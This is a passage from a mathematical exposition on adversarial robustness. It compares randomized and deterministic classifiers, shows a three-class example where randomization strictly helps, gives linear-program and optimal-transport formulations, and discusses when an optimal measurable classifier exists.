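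The other vote has a higher risk than either member, so an ensemble with the wrong threshold can be worse than no ensemble. The method of combining the members also matters. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a randomized ensemble never has a higher adversarial risk than its worst member. They also construct two linear classifiers in the plane for which a common deterministic method, adding the members' scores and choosing the label with the highest total, has a higher adversarial risk than either classifier alone. This example does not contradict the theorem about threshold votes, which requires a suitable threshold and does not cover sums of scores.

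Bungert and colleagues prove an inequality that explains the pattern in the table. For any two sets A and B,

R(A ∪ B, ε) + R(A ∩ B, ε) ≤ R(A, ε) + R(B, ε).

A class 0 input counts twice on both sides if the attacker can reach the intersection. If the attacker can reach A and B but not their intersection, the input counts twice on the right and once on the left. The same reasoning applies to class 1 inputs, with complements in place of the sets. In the four-point example, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 2/3, and the difference of 1/6 is the mass of the lowest point. The risk of a fair coin between A and B is half the left side, so the coin is at least as good as the average of A and B, but never better than both of the votes.

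Voting does have a cost. A randomized ensemble runs one member per query, while the vote usually has to run all M.

### Noise injection becomes smoothing

Other defences add random noise η to the input and pass the result to a fixed classifier f. The probability of label 1 is then

h(x) = P( f(x + η) = 1 ),

and the threshold classifier answers 1 where this probability exceeds t. For t = 1/2, this is randomized smoothing, an established method that outputs the label f gives most often under noise and that comes with certificates of robustness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that for every two-class classifier with input noise, there is a smoothing classifier with some threshold t that is at least as robust. They don't show that t = 1/2 is good enough. The construction also works for noise in the weights of a network, with h(x) as the share of noisy networks that answer 1.

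The smoothing classifier is deterministic as a mathematical function, but for a neural network the probability h(x) rarely has a usable formula. Programs usually estimate h(x) from many noisy copies of the input, so the output can vary between runs when h(x) is close to the threshold.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a way to remove this randomness. The designer draws the random values R₁, …, R_k once, in advance, and answers every query with the majority vote of the k classifiers. If k is at least on the order of log |A|, where |A| measures the size of the attacker's set of options, then with high probability the fixed vote has an adversarial loss closely related to that of the original classifier. This guarantee is weaker than the thresholding theorem, which is exact and always holds. But the procedure uses a finite number of draws, and it always gives the same input the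 same label, which the paper requires for critical decisions.

### What the proof assumes

The thresholding proof assumes little about the data or the attack. The distribution can be smooth, discrete or a mixture. The ball around x can be replaced by any set of permitted points, and that set can vary with x, because the proof only compares values of h within it. The proof does depend on four other assumptions.

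The argument requires two classes because a single number h(x) then ranks all points from most favourable to class 0 to most favourable to class 1, and every attack moves an input up or down that ranking. Describing a random choice among three labels takes two numbers, and in general no single ranking works for all the classes.

The proof requires that the attacker face no penalty for moving points. The mixtures of Pinot and colleagues are a good test of this condition because their two classifiers, h₁ and h₂, are already nested. On the line, a mixture that uses h₁ with probability 0.8 has h₁ and h₂ themselves as its threshold classifiers (again leaving aside t = 1). Without a penalty, its adversarial risk is 0.8 R(h₁, ε) + 0.2 R(h₂, ε), which cannot be below the lower of the two risks. With the penalty of 0.3 per move restored, the attacker gains nothing against the mixture from a class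 1 point just beyond the strip where the classifiers differ. Against h₂ alone, moving that point into the strip gains 0.7. The attacker's weighted average gain over the two threshold classifiers is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, compared with zero against the mixture. The equality between the mixture's risk and the average risk of its threshold classifiers becomes an inequality in the mixture's favour, so the proof no longer yields a deterministic classifier that is at least as good.

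The designer must be allowed to use the threshold classifier. This is always true if every measurable classifier is available, but a restricted family can contain the members of an ensemble without containing the best classifier obtained by voting among them, as the wedge in the four-point example shows.

Finally, the proof averages error over the data and the random draw. In the two-point example, the best deterministic rule has an error under attack of 0 on class 0 and 1 on class 1, while flipping a fair coin on the overlap gives each class an error of 1/2. The coin has a higher overall risk, but a designer who wanted to minimize the larger of the two class errors would prefer it.

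## The case that a third class changes the answer

With three classes, a randomized classifier can have a strictly lower adversarial risk than every deterministic one, even if the designer may use any measurable classifier and the attacker incurs no penalty for moving points. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) prove this with an example of three data points in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, found the same example independently.

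### Three balls that meet only in pairs

Suppose class 1 is at (0, 0), class 2 at (1, 0) and class 3 at (0.5, 0.866), each with mass 1/3. These points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The ε-balls around any two corners meet once ε reaches 0.5, half the length of a side. All three balls share a point only once ε reaches 1/√3 (about 0.577), the distance from each corner to the centre. When 0.5 ≤ ε < 1/√3, each pair of balls therefore shares a point, but no point lies in all three.

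A deterministic classifier assigns only one label to the midpoint between two corners. The attacker can move either corner's data point there, so at least one of the two can be misclassified. This holds for every pair, so at most one of the three points is safe from attack, and the classifier's adversarial risk is at least 2/3. The classifier that labels every point 1 has exactly this risk.

Where two balls overlap, a randomized classifier can choose between their labels with a fair coin toss, and in the rest of each ball it can give that ball's label. These rules never conflict, because no point lies in all three balls. Wherever the attacker moves a data point, the classifier gives the right label with probability at least 1/2, so its adversarial risk is 1/2.

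No randomized classifier has a lower risk. Let q₁ be the lowest probability with which a classifier answers 1 anywhere in the ball around point 1, and define q₂ and q₃ in the same way. These are the probabilities of a correct answer under attack. At the midpoint between points 1 and 2, labels 1 and 2 have probabilities of at least q₁ and q₂, and those probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. The same goes for the other midpoints, so

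q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1.

Adding the three inequalities and halving gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so the adversarial risk, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3, is at least 1/2.

| Perturbation radius | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest randomized risk | Randomization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε < 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 ≤ ε < 0.577 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| ε ≥ 0.577 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In the last row, the attacker can move all the data to the centre, where any answer is right only a third of the time.

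In their 2025 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues instead use the coordinates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sides then have length √2, and the gap exists for ε from 0.707 up to 0.816. These coordinates extend easily to K classes, for which the gap is at least 1/2 − 1/K.

The triangle does not have to be equilateral, but it must be acute. In a right-angled or obtuse triangle, the midpoint of the longest side is at least as close to the opposite corner as to the other two, so all three balls contain it as soon as the balls around the two most distant corners meet.

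The masses do not have to be equal either. If the largest mass is w, the lowest deterministic risk is 1 − w, because the classifier protects the heaviest point. The lowest randomized risk is the smaller of 1 − w and 1/2. The gap is 1/2 − w if w is below 1/2, and zero otherwise. With masses of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, the gap is 0.1. Dai and colleagues give the larger of w and 1/2 as the optimal loss, but it is the optimal probability of success.

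How distance is measured matters more. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, as with the limit on pixel values in the CIFAR datasets, the balls are squares or cubes. If every two of three such cubes overlap, all three share a point, because this is true of intervals on a line and therefore of each coordinate. The triangle then gives no gap, although Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that larger sets of points can still give one.

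### Where the two-class proof fails

The two-class proof in effect uses two thresholds, t for label 1 and 1 − t for label 0. Exactly one label passes its threshold at each point, and if t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so is 1 − t.

The natural extension to three classes uses thresholds t₁, t₂ and t₃, and assigns label i where its probability is above tᵢ. In the triangle, a common threshold does not work. In each overlap, both labels have probabilities above the threshold if it is less than 1/2, and neither does if it is 1/2 or more, so the rule never selects exactly one of them.

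Giving each class its own threshold does not help. The sum t₁ + t₂ must be at least 1 so that labels 1 and 2 are never both accepted at the same point, whatever their probabilities. But the averaging works only if each threshold is uniform between 0 and 1, so each averages 1/2 and t₁ + t₂ averages 1. Since the sum is never below 1, it must always equal 1. The same reasoning applies to t₁ + t₃ and t₂ + t₃. If all three sums equal 1, every threshold is 1/2, so none is uniform. With two classes, only one sum must equal 1, and the thresholds t and 1 − t meet that condition.

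Choosing the most probable label does not repair the proof. The optimal randomized classifier has a tie in every overlap, and any way of breaking the ties gives a deterministic classifier with an adversarial risk of at least 2/3, and sometimes 1. For example, let f answer 1 where balls 1 and 2 overlap, 2 where balls 2 and 3 overlap, and 3 where balls 3 and 1 overlap. Let g give the other label in each overlap, and let both answer correctly in the rest of each ball. Each ball contains one overlap where f is wrong about its data point and another where g is wrong, so both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 1.

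Choosing between f and g with a fair coin still gives a risk of only 1/2, because it produces the same label probabilities as the optimal randomized classifier. The attacker has to move each data point to one overlap or the other before knowing which classifier will be used, and guesses wrong half the time. In a two-class problem, the threshold classifiers are nested, so the attacker doesn't need to guess. If the coin instead selects f with probability 0.51, the risk is 0.51. The most probable label in each overlap is then the one f assigns, so always choosing the most probable label raises the risk to 1.

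### Finite data as a linear program

The inequalities for the triangle are a special case of a method by Dai and colleagues that works for any finite set of data points. A set of data points is a conflict if they all have different labels and their ε-balls share a point, so the attacker can make them all look identical. The conflicts are the edges of the conflict hypergraph, which, unlike an ordinary graph, can have edges with any number of points. A single point counts as a conflict too, and no conflict has more points than there are classes.

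Let p_v be the mass of data point v, and let q_v be its robust success probability, meaning the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label anywhere in the ball around v. The best randomized classifier solves

maximize Σ p_v q_v,

subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every v, and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the points of each conflict.

The lowest adversarial risk is 1 minus this maximum. The objective and the constraints are linear in the q_v, so finding the maximum is a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve quickly. For deterministic classifiers, each q_v must also be 0 or 1, which makes the problem an integer program. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the integer program is set packing and the linear program is fractional set packing, both well-known problems in graph theory.

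To justify this, we have to show that every classifier satisfies the constraints and that every solution of the constraints comes from a classifier. The first claim follows by the same argument as for the triangle. For any conflict, let x′ be a point that lies in all its balls. The robust success probability of each data point in the conflict is at most the probability of its label at x′. Since the labels are all different, their probabilities at x′ sum to at most 1, and so do the robust success probabilities.

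For the converse, suppose that numbers q_v satisfy the constraints, and build a classifier as follows:

- At each input x′, list the data points whose balls contain x′.
- For each label, take the highest q_v among the listed points with that label, or 0 if there are none. This is the provisional probability of the label at x′.
- If the provisional probabilities sum to less than 1, give the remainder to any label.

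The sum can never exceed 1, because the points that supply the highest values have different labels and all have x′ in their balls. They form a conflict, so their q_v sum to at most 1. Everywhere in the ball around v, the correct label has a probability of at least q_v, as required. If every q_v is 0 or 1, a single label receives probability 1 at each x′, and the classifier is deterministic. The same construction therefore justifies both programs. It also shows that an optimal randomized classifier exists for finite data, because a linear program of this kind attains its maximum. (Continuous data require a longer argument.)

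A four-point example by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues has constraints of different sizes. The points have different classes and equal masses. The first three balls have a common point, and the fourth ball meets only the third. The main constraints are

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₃ + q₄ ≤ 1.

Together they limit the sum of all four q_v to 2, so the risk is at least 1/2. Setting q₂ and q₄ to 1 and the others to 0 reaches this limit, so a deterministic classifier is optimal.

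For deterministic classifiers, conflicts among three or more points add no restriction beyond the pairwise ones. If each q_v is 0 or 1 and the sum over a conflict exceeds 1, at least two of its points have q_v = 1, which already violates a pairwise constraint. The best deterministic classifier therefore protects the heaviest set of points in which no two conflict. Larger conflicts do restrict randomized classifiers further. In the triangle, the pairwise constraints allow q = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), a corner of the permitted region that no deterministic classifier or average of deterministic solutions can reach. If the three balls share a point, the constraint q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 excludes this corner, and randomness no longer gives an advantage.

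With two classes, every conflict has at most two points, one from each class. Dai and colleagues note that every corner of the permitted region has only zeros and ones as coordinates in this case. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner, so some optimal solution has only zeros and ones. This agrees with the thresholding argument, which also gives a zero gap for two classes.

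The deterministic problem is generally harder to solve than the linear program. Finding the heaviest set of points without a conflict is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The linear program is easy to solve once the conflicts are listed, but the list can be very long. If class i has nᵢ data points, the number of candidate sets is the product of 1 + nᵢ over all classes.

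Dai and colleagues tested the linear program on a less artificial version of the triangle. They drew 1,000 points from each of three round bell curves in the plane, with centres at distance 3 from the origin. They then compared the optimum with the better of two deterministic classifiers, one that always gives the same answer and one that divides the plane into three regions. The better classifier matched the optimal risk up to ε = 2.5 when the bell curves had a variance of 0.05, and up to ε = 2.3 when the variance was 0.5. Beyond those values its risk was higher. If the centres are evenly spaced, the balls of radius ε around them meet in pairs from about ε = 2.6 and all together at ε = 3, so the difference begins near the radius that the triangle predicts, and somewhat earlier for more scattered data. This difference is only an upper limit on the randomization gap in the sample, since another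 deterministic classifier might have done better than the two they tried.

### The attacker's half of the problem

Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes an attack. It assigns a mass z_e to each conflict e, and solves

minimize Σ z_e,

subject to z_e ≥ 0 for every e, and, for every data point v, Σ z_e ≥ p_v over the conflicts that contain v.

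For each conflict, the attacker chooses a meeting place that lies in the balls around all of its data points. Each of these points sends at most z_e of its mass there, and the constraint guarantees that the attacker can place all the mass of every point. No class has more than z_e at the meeting place, so any classifier is right on at most z_e of the mass there. Summed over all meeting places, its success is at most Σ z_e.

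In the triangle, the optimal attack has z_e = 1/6 for each pair. The attacker moves half of each corner's mass to each of the two nearest midpoints. Each midpoint then holds a mass of 1/6 from each of two classes, so the classifier can correctly label a mass of at most 1/6 at each midpoint and 1/2 in total. With masses of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the attacker still uses all three midpoints, moving 0.25 from each of points 1 and 2 to their midpoint, 0.15 from each of points 1 and 3 to theirs, and 0.1 from each of points 2 and 3 to theirs.

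If one class has more than half the mass, the other two cannot match all of it. With masses of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the attacker sends all of classes 2 and 3 to meet equal amounts of class 1, and the remaining 0.2 of class 1 stays where it is. The classifier can then do no better than answer 1 everywhere, which classifies 0.6 of the mass correctly. García Trillos and colleagues check that the attacker would do worse by matching some of class 2 with class 3, because that would leave more of class 1 unmatched.

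When the classes have equal mass, the attacker's even split between midpoints and the randomized classifier with risk 1/2 form an equilibrium. A defender limited to deterministic classifiers errs with probability 1/2 when the attacker commits first and 2/3 when the defender does. The difference of 1/6 is the randomization gap, in line with the minimax theorem of Meunier and colleagues. No deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium, because its adversarial risk would have to be 1/2 and is at least 2/3. García Trillos and colleagues reach the same conclusion by relabelling the places to which the attacker has moved the data. They claim that the new classifier makes no errors, which is not always true because the attacker may have moved two classes to the same place. Comparing the risks, as above, does not require this claim.

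### Optimal transport with several marginals

Continuous data have infinitely many possible conflicts, so a finite linear program is not enough. García Trillos and colleagues instead use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another at the lowest cost. In the case relevant here, moving a point has zero cost up to distance ε and is impossible beyond it.

Let μᵢ be the distribution of the class i data, with a total mass equal to the share of that class, and let the attacker change it to μ̃ᵢ. A defender who knows the new distributions answers at each place with the class that has the most mass there. The defender's success is then the total mass of λ, the smallest distribution that is at least as large as every μ̃ᵢ at every place. The attacker therefore solves

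minimize the total mass of λ, subject to λ ≥ μ̃ᵢ for every class i.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary barycenter is a kind of average, a single distribution that several others can reach with little movement. In the generalized version, each class may cover only part of λ, and the aim is to make the total mass of λ small. In the triangle, λ has a mass of 1/6 at each of the three midpoints, for a total of 1/2, and each class covers two of them.

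The next step divides λ according to which classes meet at each place. All the mass then comes from groups of data points that have at most one point per class and whose balls share a common point. Each group adds its mass to the defender's success only once, however many classes it contains, so the attacker chooses groups that make their total mass as small as possible. For finite data, the groups are the conflicts, and the attacker's problem is the dual linear program again.

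The attacker sometimes does worse by making each group as large as possible. Suppose that three points of different classes can all meet, and that each also has a neighbour of another class that can meet only that point. If all six points have equal mass, pairing each point with its neighbour produces three groups. Combining the original three leaves their neighbours alone and produces four groups, which is worse for the attacker.

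An ordinary transport plan is a joint distribution over pairs of points, and its marginals are the distributions of each point in the pair. García Trillos and colleagues show that the adversarial problem is equivalent to a multimarginal transport problem, in which a plan is a joint distribution over tuples of K labelled data points, where K is the number of classes. They add a dummy element to mark empty places, so a tuple can contain fewer than K data points. Each of the K marginals must be half data and half dummy. The cost of a tuple is the optimal success against an attack in a small problem that contains only the tuple's data points, each with mass 1/K. The lowest average cost is half the optimal success in the original problem.

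For the triangle, a tuple of all three corners has cost 1/2, and a tuple of three dummies has cost 0. A plan that uses the corners in random order half the time and the dummies otherwise has the required marginals. Its average cost is 1/4, half the optimal success of 1/2. The attack comes from the small problem for the three corners, in which each corner splits its mass evenly between its two midpoints.

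The classifier comes from the dual of the transport problem, which assigns a success probability to each data point. At x′, the classifier gives label i the highest of these probabilities among the class i points within ε of x′, as in the finite construction. García Trillos and colleagues prove that this classifier and the attack form an equilibrium if both problems have solutions and the classifier is measurable, which it is for finite data.

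With two classes, the dummy is unnecessary, and the attacker only has to match as much class 0 mass as possible with class 1 mass within 2ε of it. With three or more classes, distances between pairs of points no longer determine which groups can meet, and the problem takes much more computation. For n data points, the number of steps in multimarginal Sinkhorn, a standard algorithm, grows roughly as n to the power K. García Trillos and colleagues warn that general-purpose methods may be too slow for more than four classes.

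## Whether the lowest risk is attained by a measurable classifier

With finitely many data points, some classifier always attains the lowest adversarial risk. When the data are continuous, the risk is an integral that may not exist for some classifiers. Even if it exists, a sequence of better and better classifiers might not lead to a best one.

### Sets with and without a probability

A probability distribution assigns a mass to every Borel set, which is a set that can be built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, but not to every set of inputs. As before, let A be the region where a two-class classifier outputs 1, and let Aᵋ be the set of points within ε of A. The risk includes the class 0 mass of Aᵋ, so Aᵋ must have a mass too.

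If the attacker must move a point by less than ε, then Aᵋ is a union of open balls, so it is open and hence Borel for any set A. Bungert and colleagues chose open balls partly for this reason. The same holds for a randomized classifier h, because the points from which the attacker can reach a value of h above t also form an open set.

With closed balls, Aᵋ need not be Borel even if A is. For example, suppose A is part of the surface of a cylinder with radius ε in three-dimensional space. Each point on the surface is exactly ε away from one point on the axis and farther from all the others, so Aᵋ meets the axis exactly in the projection of A onto the axis. Mikhail Suslin discovered in 1917 that a Borel set in the plane can have a projection that is not Borel. Wrapping a narrow copy of such a set around the cylinder gives a Borel set A for which Aᵋ is not Borel. With open balls, Aᵋ would not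 meet the axis.

The usual remedy is to allow more sets. The completion of a measure ν extends ν to every set that differs from a Borel set only inside a set of ν-mass zero. A set is universally measurable if the completion of every finite Borel measure is defined on it. These sets form the universal σ-algebra, where a σ-algebra is a collection of sets closed under complements and countable unions.

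Awasthi and colleagues show that Aᵋ is universally measurable for every Borel set A in a complete separable metric space, such as R^d. The set of pairs (x, a) with a in A and within ε of x is Borel, and Aᵋ is its projection onto the x coordinate. The projection of a Borel set need not be Borel, but it is universally measurable by a standard theorem. Every data distribution can therefore be extended to assign Aᵋ a definite mass, so the closed-ball risk is well defined for every Borel classifier. García Trillos and colleagues extend the class distributions in the same way to define the risk of a randomized classifier.

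### The limit of better and better sets

Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the two classes, each with a total mass equal to the share of its class, and let Aᶜ be the complement of A. The risk is

R(A, ε) = P₀(Aᵋ) + P₁((Aᶜ)ᵋ).

Awasthi and colleagues use the direct method of the calculus of variations to prove that some set A minimizes the adversarial risk. They take sets A₁, A₂, … whose risks approach the infimum, pass to a subsequence that converges in a suitable sense, and show that the limit's risk is no higher than the infimum.

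The hard part is convergence. Suppose A_n consists of evenly spaced stripes that get narrower as n grows. A typical point then keeps switching between inside and outside A_n, and no subsequence of the sets converges. But once the gaps between the stripes are narrower than ε, every point is within ε of a stripe, so the enlarged sets A_nᵋ all equal the whole space and therefore converge.

Similarly, every sequence of sets A_n in R^d has a subsequence whose enlargements A_nᵋ converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The proof uses a compactness theorem from a textbook by Rockafellar and Wets, by which a subsequence of the A_n approaches some closed set L. This means that every point of L is a limit of points of the A_n, and that points chosen from infinitely many A_n can accumulate only in L. A point less than ε from L is then in A_nᵋ for all large n, and a point more than ε from L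 is in none of them for large n. Only points at a distance of exactly ε can keep switching in and out of the enlargements. Each of these points lies on the surface of an open ball of radius ε that contains none of the others, so they leave a sizeable part of the space around it empty, and a set this thin near each of its points has zero volume.

Now let A be the set of points that belong to infinitely many A_n, and suppose that class 0 has a density, so that sets of zero volume have no class 0 mass. The limit has an optimal risk for the following reasons:

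- If an input can reach A, it can reach a point that lies in infinitely many A_n, so the input is in A_nᵋ for infinitely many n. Since these enlargements converge for almost all class 0 inputs, P₀(Aᵋ) is at most the limit of P₀(A_nᵋ).
- If an input can reach the complement of A, it can reach a point that lies outside A_n for all large n. The input is then in (A_nᶜ)ᵋ for all large n. Fatou's lemma says that the mass of such inputs is at most the lower limit of P₁((A_nᶜ)ᵋ).
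- Adding the two bounds gives R(A, ε) ≤ lim R(A_n, ε), which is the infimum.

Only one class needs a density, because the bound for class 1 uses inputs that stay in the enlarged sets from some point on. If class 1 has the density instead, swapping the labels gives the same result.

The proof also shows that every sequence of sets whose risks approach the infimum has a subsequence with an optimal limit of this kind. By contrast, the function 1/x² approaches its infimum of 0 as x goes to infinity, where x has no finite limit and the function has no minimum. Awasthi and colleagues hope that the existence of these convergent subsequences will help to analyse training with surrogate losses, which replace the zero-one loss because they are easier to minimize.

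### Removing the parts that are too thin

An optimal classifier can still answer 1 at points that lie in no ball of radius ε inside A. As mentioned earlier, switching the answer to 0 there never raises the risk. To make this change, Awasthi and colleagues define A⁻ᵋ as the set of points from which the attacker cannot leave A. In other words, A⁻ᵋ contains the centres of all the closed balls of radius ε that fit inside A. Enlarging this set again gives

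B = (A⁻ᵋ)ᵋ,

which is the union of those balls.

On a line with ε = 1, let A be the union of the intervals [0, 3] and [10, 10.5]. Shrinking A by ε leaves only [1, 2], and enlarging that by ε gives [0, 3]. The short interval disappears because no interval of length 2 fits inside it. In the plane, shrinking and then enlarging a square rounds off its corners.

The class 1 error stays the same, because a ball of radius ε fits inside B exactly when it fits inside A. The class 0 error cannot increase, because B is a subset of A, so any ball that meets B also meets A. Enlarging A first and then shrinking it has the same effect with the classes swapped: the class 0 error stays the same and the class 1 error cannot increase.

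Awasthi and colleagues call a region pseudo-certifiably robust if every point in it belongs to some closed ball of radius ε inside the region. They prove that some optimal classifier has a label 1 region with this property, and that some optimal classifier, not necessarily the same one, has a label 0 region with it. The property is weaker than certified robustness, which requires the ball centred on each point to have a single label. No classifier that uses both labels can have certified robustness everywhere, because points close to the boundary lack it.

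### Corrections to the 2021 proof

The extended version of the paper corrects two errors in the NeurIPS 2021 version. The conference version defined pseudo-certifiable robustness differently, which led to a mistake in the existence theorem. It also claimed that in any metric space Aᵋ is universally measurable whenever A is. The corrected theorem for metric spaces requires A to be Borel and the space to be complete and separable.

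The extended version also adds the condition that at least one class has a density, and it covers the norms that the original theorem left out. A sentence after the new theorem still says that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists "for any distribution", which is broader than the theorem.

The extended version still claims that, in R^d, Aᵋ is universally measurable whenever A is, but the proof has a gap. The proof shifts A by each vector h in the ball of radius ε and collects the pairs (h, x + h) for x in A. It then treats every h as paired with all of Aᵋ, although each h is paired only with the copy of A shifted by h. The claim also appears to be false in three dimensions, because some universally measurable sets in the plane have projections that are not universally measurable, and one can wrap such a set around the cylinder.

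The existence of an optimal classifier does not depend on this claim. If the A_n are Borel, so is the set of points that belong to infinitely many of them, and the theorem for Borel sets is enough to define its risk. The claim matters later, when the proof removes thin parts, because it then enlarges A⁻ᵋ, which may not be Borel.

### A proof through perimeters

Bungert and colleagues use a different method to prove that an optimal classifier exists for two classes, with open balls and Borel sets. Their result covers quite general metric spaces and does not require either class to have a density. They first solve the convex version of the perimeter problem described earlier, which replaces sets with functions u that take values between 0 and 1. They then take level sets of an optimal u.

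The wider choice of functions solves the convergence problem. Under weak-* convergence, which compares functions only through their averages, every sequence of functions with values between 0 and 1 has a convergent subsequence. For instance, functions that alternate between 0 and 1 on ever narrower stripes of equal width converge to the constant function 1/2. The relaxed problem permits this limit even though it is not the indicator function of a set. The objective is also lower semicontinuous, so its value at the limit is no higher than the values it approaches along the sequence.

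Changing a classifier at a single point does not change averages, but an attacker can exploit it. Bungert and colleagues therefore begin with a weaker attacker, who ignores all sets of zero mass under a reference measure ν. This means replacing the supremum over the ball with an essential supremum.

The lowest risk can come out too low if the reference measure ν is poorly chosen. Suppose ν is the data distribution, with class 0 at −1 and class 1 at 1, each with mass 1/2. The weaker attacker can use only these two points, so any classifier that labels both correctly has zero risk for every ε up to 2. The real attacker can move both points to the same place once ε exceeds 1, so the true lowest risk is then 1/2. To avoid this, ν must cover every place the attacker can reach. It must also cover all the data and satisfy a mild condition on how fast the mass of a small ball grows with its radius.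 In R^d, the sum of the data distribution and a Gaussian works if the data have a density or consist of finitely many points.

The last step removes the isolated points that the real attacker could have used. Let D₁ be the set of data points whose open ball has label 1 almost everywhere, and let D₀ be the corresponding set for label 0. Bungert and colleagues give label 1 to every point in the balls around D₁ and label 0 to every point in the balls around D₀, which changes the classifier only on a set of zero ν-mass. These labels never conflict. If a ball around a point of D₁ overlapped a ball around a point of D₀, their intersection would contain a small ball with positive ν-mass, and almost all of it would have both labels, which is impossible. The construction does not work for closed balls, because they can touch at a single point without sharing any small ball.

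Bungert and colleagues also use the perimeter to prove that, in Euclidean space, for every ε > 0 some optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, meaning that the boundary is locally the graph of a differentiable function whose slope varies continuously. This holds even if the data consist of scattered points.

### A saddle point for any number of classes

García Trillos and colleagues extend existence to any number of classes by letting the attacker choose a distribution. After the designer has chosen a classifier f, the attacker replaces the data distribution μ with some μ̃ and pays a transport cost C(μ, μ̃). The designer solves

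minimize over f the largest value over μ̃ of R(f, μ̃) − C(μ, μ̃),

where R(f, μ̃) is the ordinary risk on the new data. In the case of most interest here, moves of at most ε are again free and longer ones have infinite cost. Measurability is no obstacle in this distributional model, because R(f, μ̃) is the integral of a Borel function against a Borel measure.

Their main theorem says that there are a Borel classifier f* and a distribution μ̃* that form a saddle point. For every classifier f and every distribution μ̃,

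R(f*, μ̃) − C(μ, μ̃) ≤ R(f*, μ̃*) − C(μ, μ̃*) ≤ R(f, μ̃*) − C(μ, μ̃*).

Neither side can improve by deviating alone, so f* has the lowest adversarial risk of all randomized classifiers.

When the attacker can move each input by at most ε, the theorem assumes a form of compactness: every bounded sequence of inputs must have a convergent subsequence. Euclidean space has this property, as do finite-dimensional surfaces with distances measured along the surface, but infinite-dimensional spaces of functions do not.

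For finite data, the probability that the optimal classifier assigns to label i at x′ is the highest robust success probability among class i points within ε of x′. With uncountably many data points, this maximum becomes a supremum over an uncountable set, and the result may not be Borel. This problem arises because the cost jumps from zero to infinity at distance ε. García Trillos and colleagues replace this cost with a sequence of continuous costs that increase towards it. Each continuous cost yields a Borel classifier, and they take the limit of these classifiers.

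Their 2023 manuscript takes the upper limit of each class's probability separately, but these limits can sum to more than 1. For example, if the classifiers alternate between certainty of label 1 and certainty of label 2 at some input, both upper limits are 1. A small repair is to first average the classifiers along the sequence so that the success probabilities of almost all data points converge, and then take lower limits, which never sum to more than 1. The rest of the argument still works, so the theorem holds.

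García Trillos and colleagues then connect the distributional model to the two versions with balls. Their classifier also minimizes the closed-ball risk. A closed ball of radius ε contains the open ball of that radius and lies inside every larger open ball with the same center, so the lowest closed-ball risk at ε is between the lowest open-ball risk at ε and the lowest open-ball risk at any larger radius. The lowest open-ball risk never decreases as the radius grows, so it can jump at only countably many radii. At every other radius the two lowest risks are equal, and every optimal classifier for closed balls is also optimal for open ones. The two lowest risks differ in the earlier example of two points exactly 2ε apart.

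For two classes, thresholding the optimal Borel randomized classifier gives an optimal Borel deterministic one. This improves on the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues because neither class needs a density and the optimal set is Borel.

| Existence result | Classes | Attacker's ball | Optimal classifier | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | 2 | Closed | Deterministic | R^d, and at least one class has a density |
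| Bungert and colleagues | 2 | Open | Deterministic, Borel | A suitable reference measure exists |
| García Trillos and colleagues | Any number | Closed, and open at all but countably many radii | Randomized, Borel; also deterministic for 2 classes | Bounded sequences have convergent subsequences |

The theorem for any number of classes guarantees that an optimal robust classifier exists only if randomized classifiers are allowed. In the triangle example, the saddle point contains the classifier that tosses a fair coin in each overlap, and no deterministic classifier matches its risk. García Trillos and colleagues warn that the deterministic and randomized problems may differ when there are more than two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025), which builds on the result, also defines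 a classifier as a map from inputs to probability distributions over labels.

### The best deterministic classifier with three or more classes

The saddle-point theorem covers only randomized classifiers, so it leaves open whether the lowest deterministic risk is attained when there are more than two classes. For open balls in R^d, a short argument shows that it is. The argument is an original sketch, not a published theorem, but it uses the same compactness fact as the proof by Awasthi and colleagues.

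Let there be K classes with distributions μ₁, …, μ_K. Given a deterministic classifier, let C_i be the set of points whose whole open ball has label i. These are the points that the classifier protects if they belong to class i. Its adversarial risk is

1 − Σ μ_i(C_i), with the sum over all K classes.

Each C_i is closed because its complement, the set of points from which the attacker can reach another label, is open. Points in different C_i are at least 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would lie in both of their balls and have two labels.

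Conversely, let C₁, …, C_K be closed sets such that points in different sets are at least 2ε apart. Their open enlargements by ε do not overlap, so a classifier can give label i to the whole enlargement of C_i and any fixed label elsewhere. This classifier is Borel and protects every C_i. Finding the best deterministic classifier is therefore the same as choosing closed sets, at least 2ε apart, that maximize the total mass Σ μ_i(C_i).

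Some choice attains this maximum, for the following reasons:

- Take a sequence of choices whose total masses approach the supremum. By the theorem of Rockafellar and Wets, applied to one class after another, a subsequence of the sets for each class i approaches a closed set C_i.
- Points of different limits are still at least 2ε apart. Any two such points are limits of points at least 2ε apart, and distance is continuous.
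- No mass disappears in the limit. A point that belongs to infinitely many of the sets for class i also belongs to C_i, so μ_i(C_i) is at least the upper limit of their masses. This property is upper semicontinuity.

The limit sets therefore have the largest possible total mass, and the classifier built from them has the lowest deterministic risk. The argument works for any data distribution, norm and number of classes, but it does not close the randomization gap.

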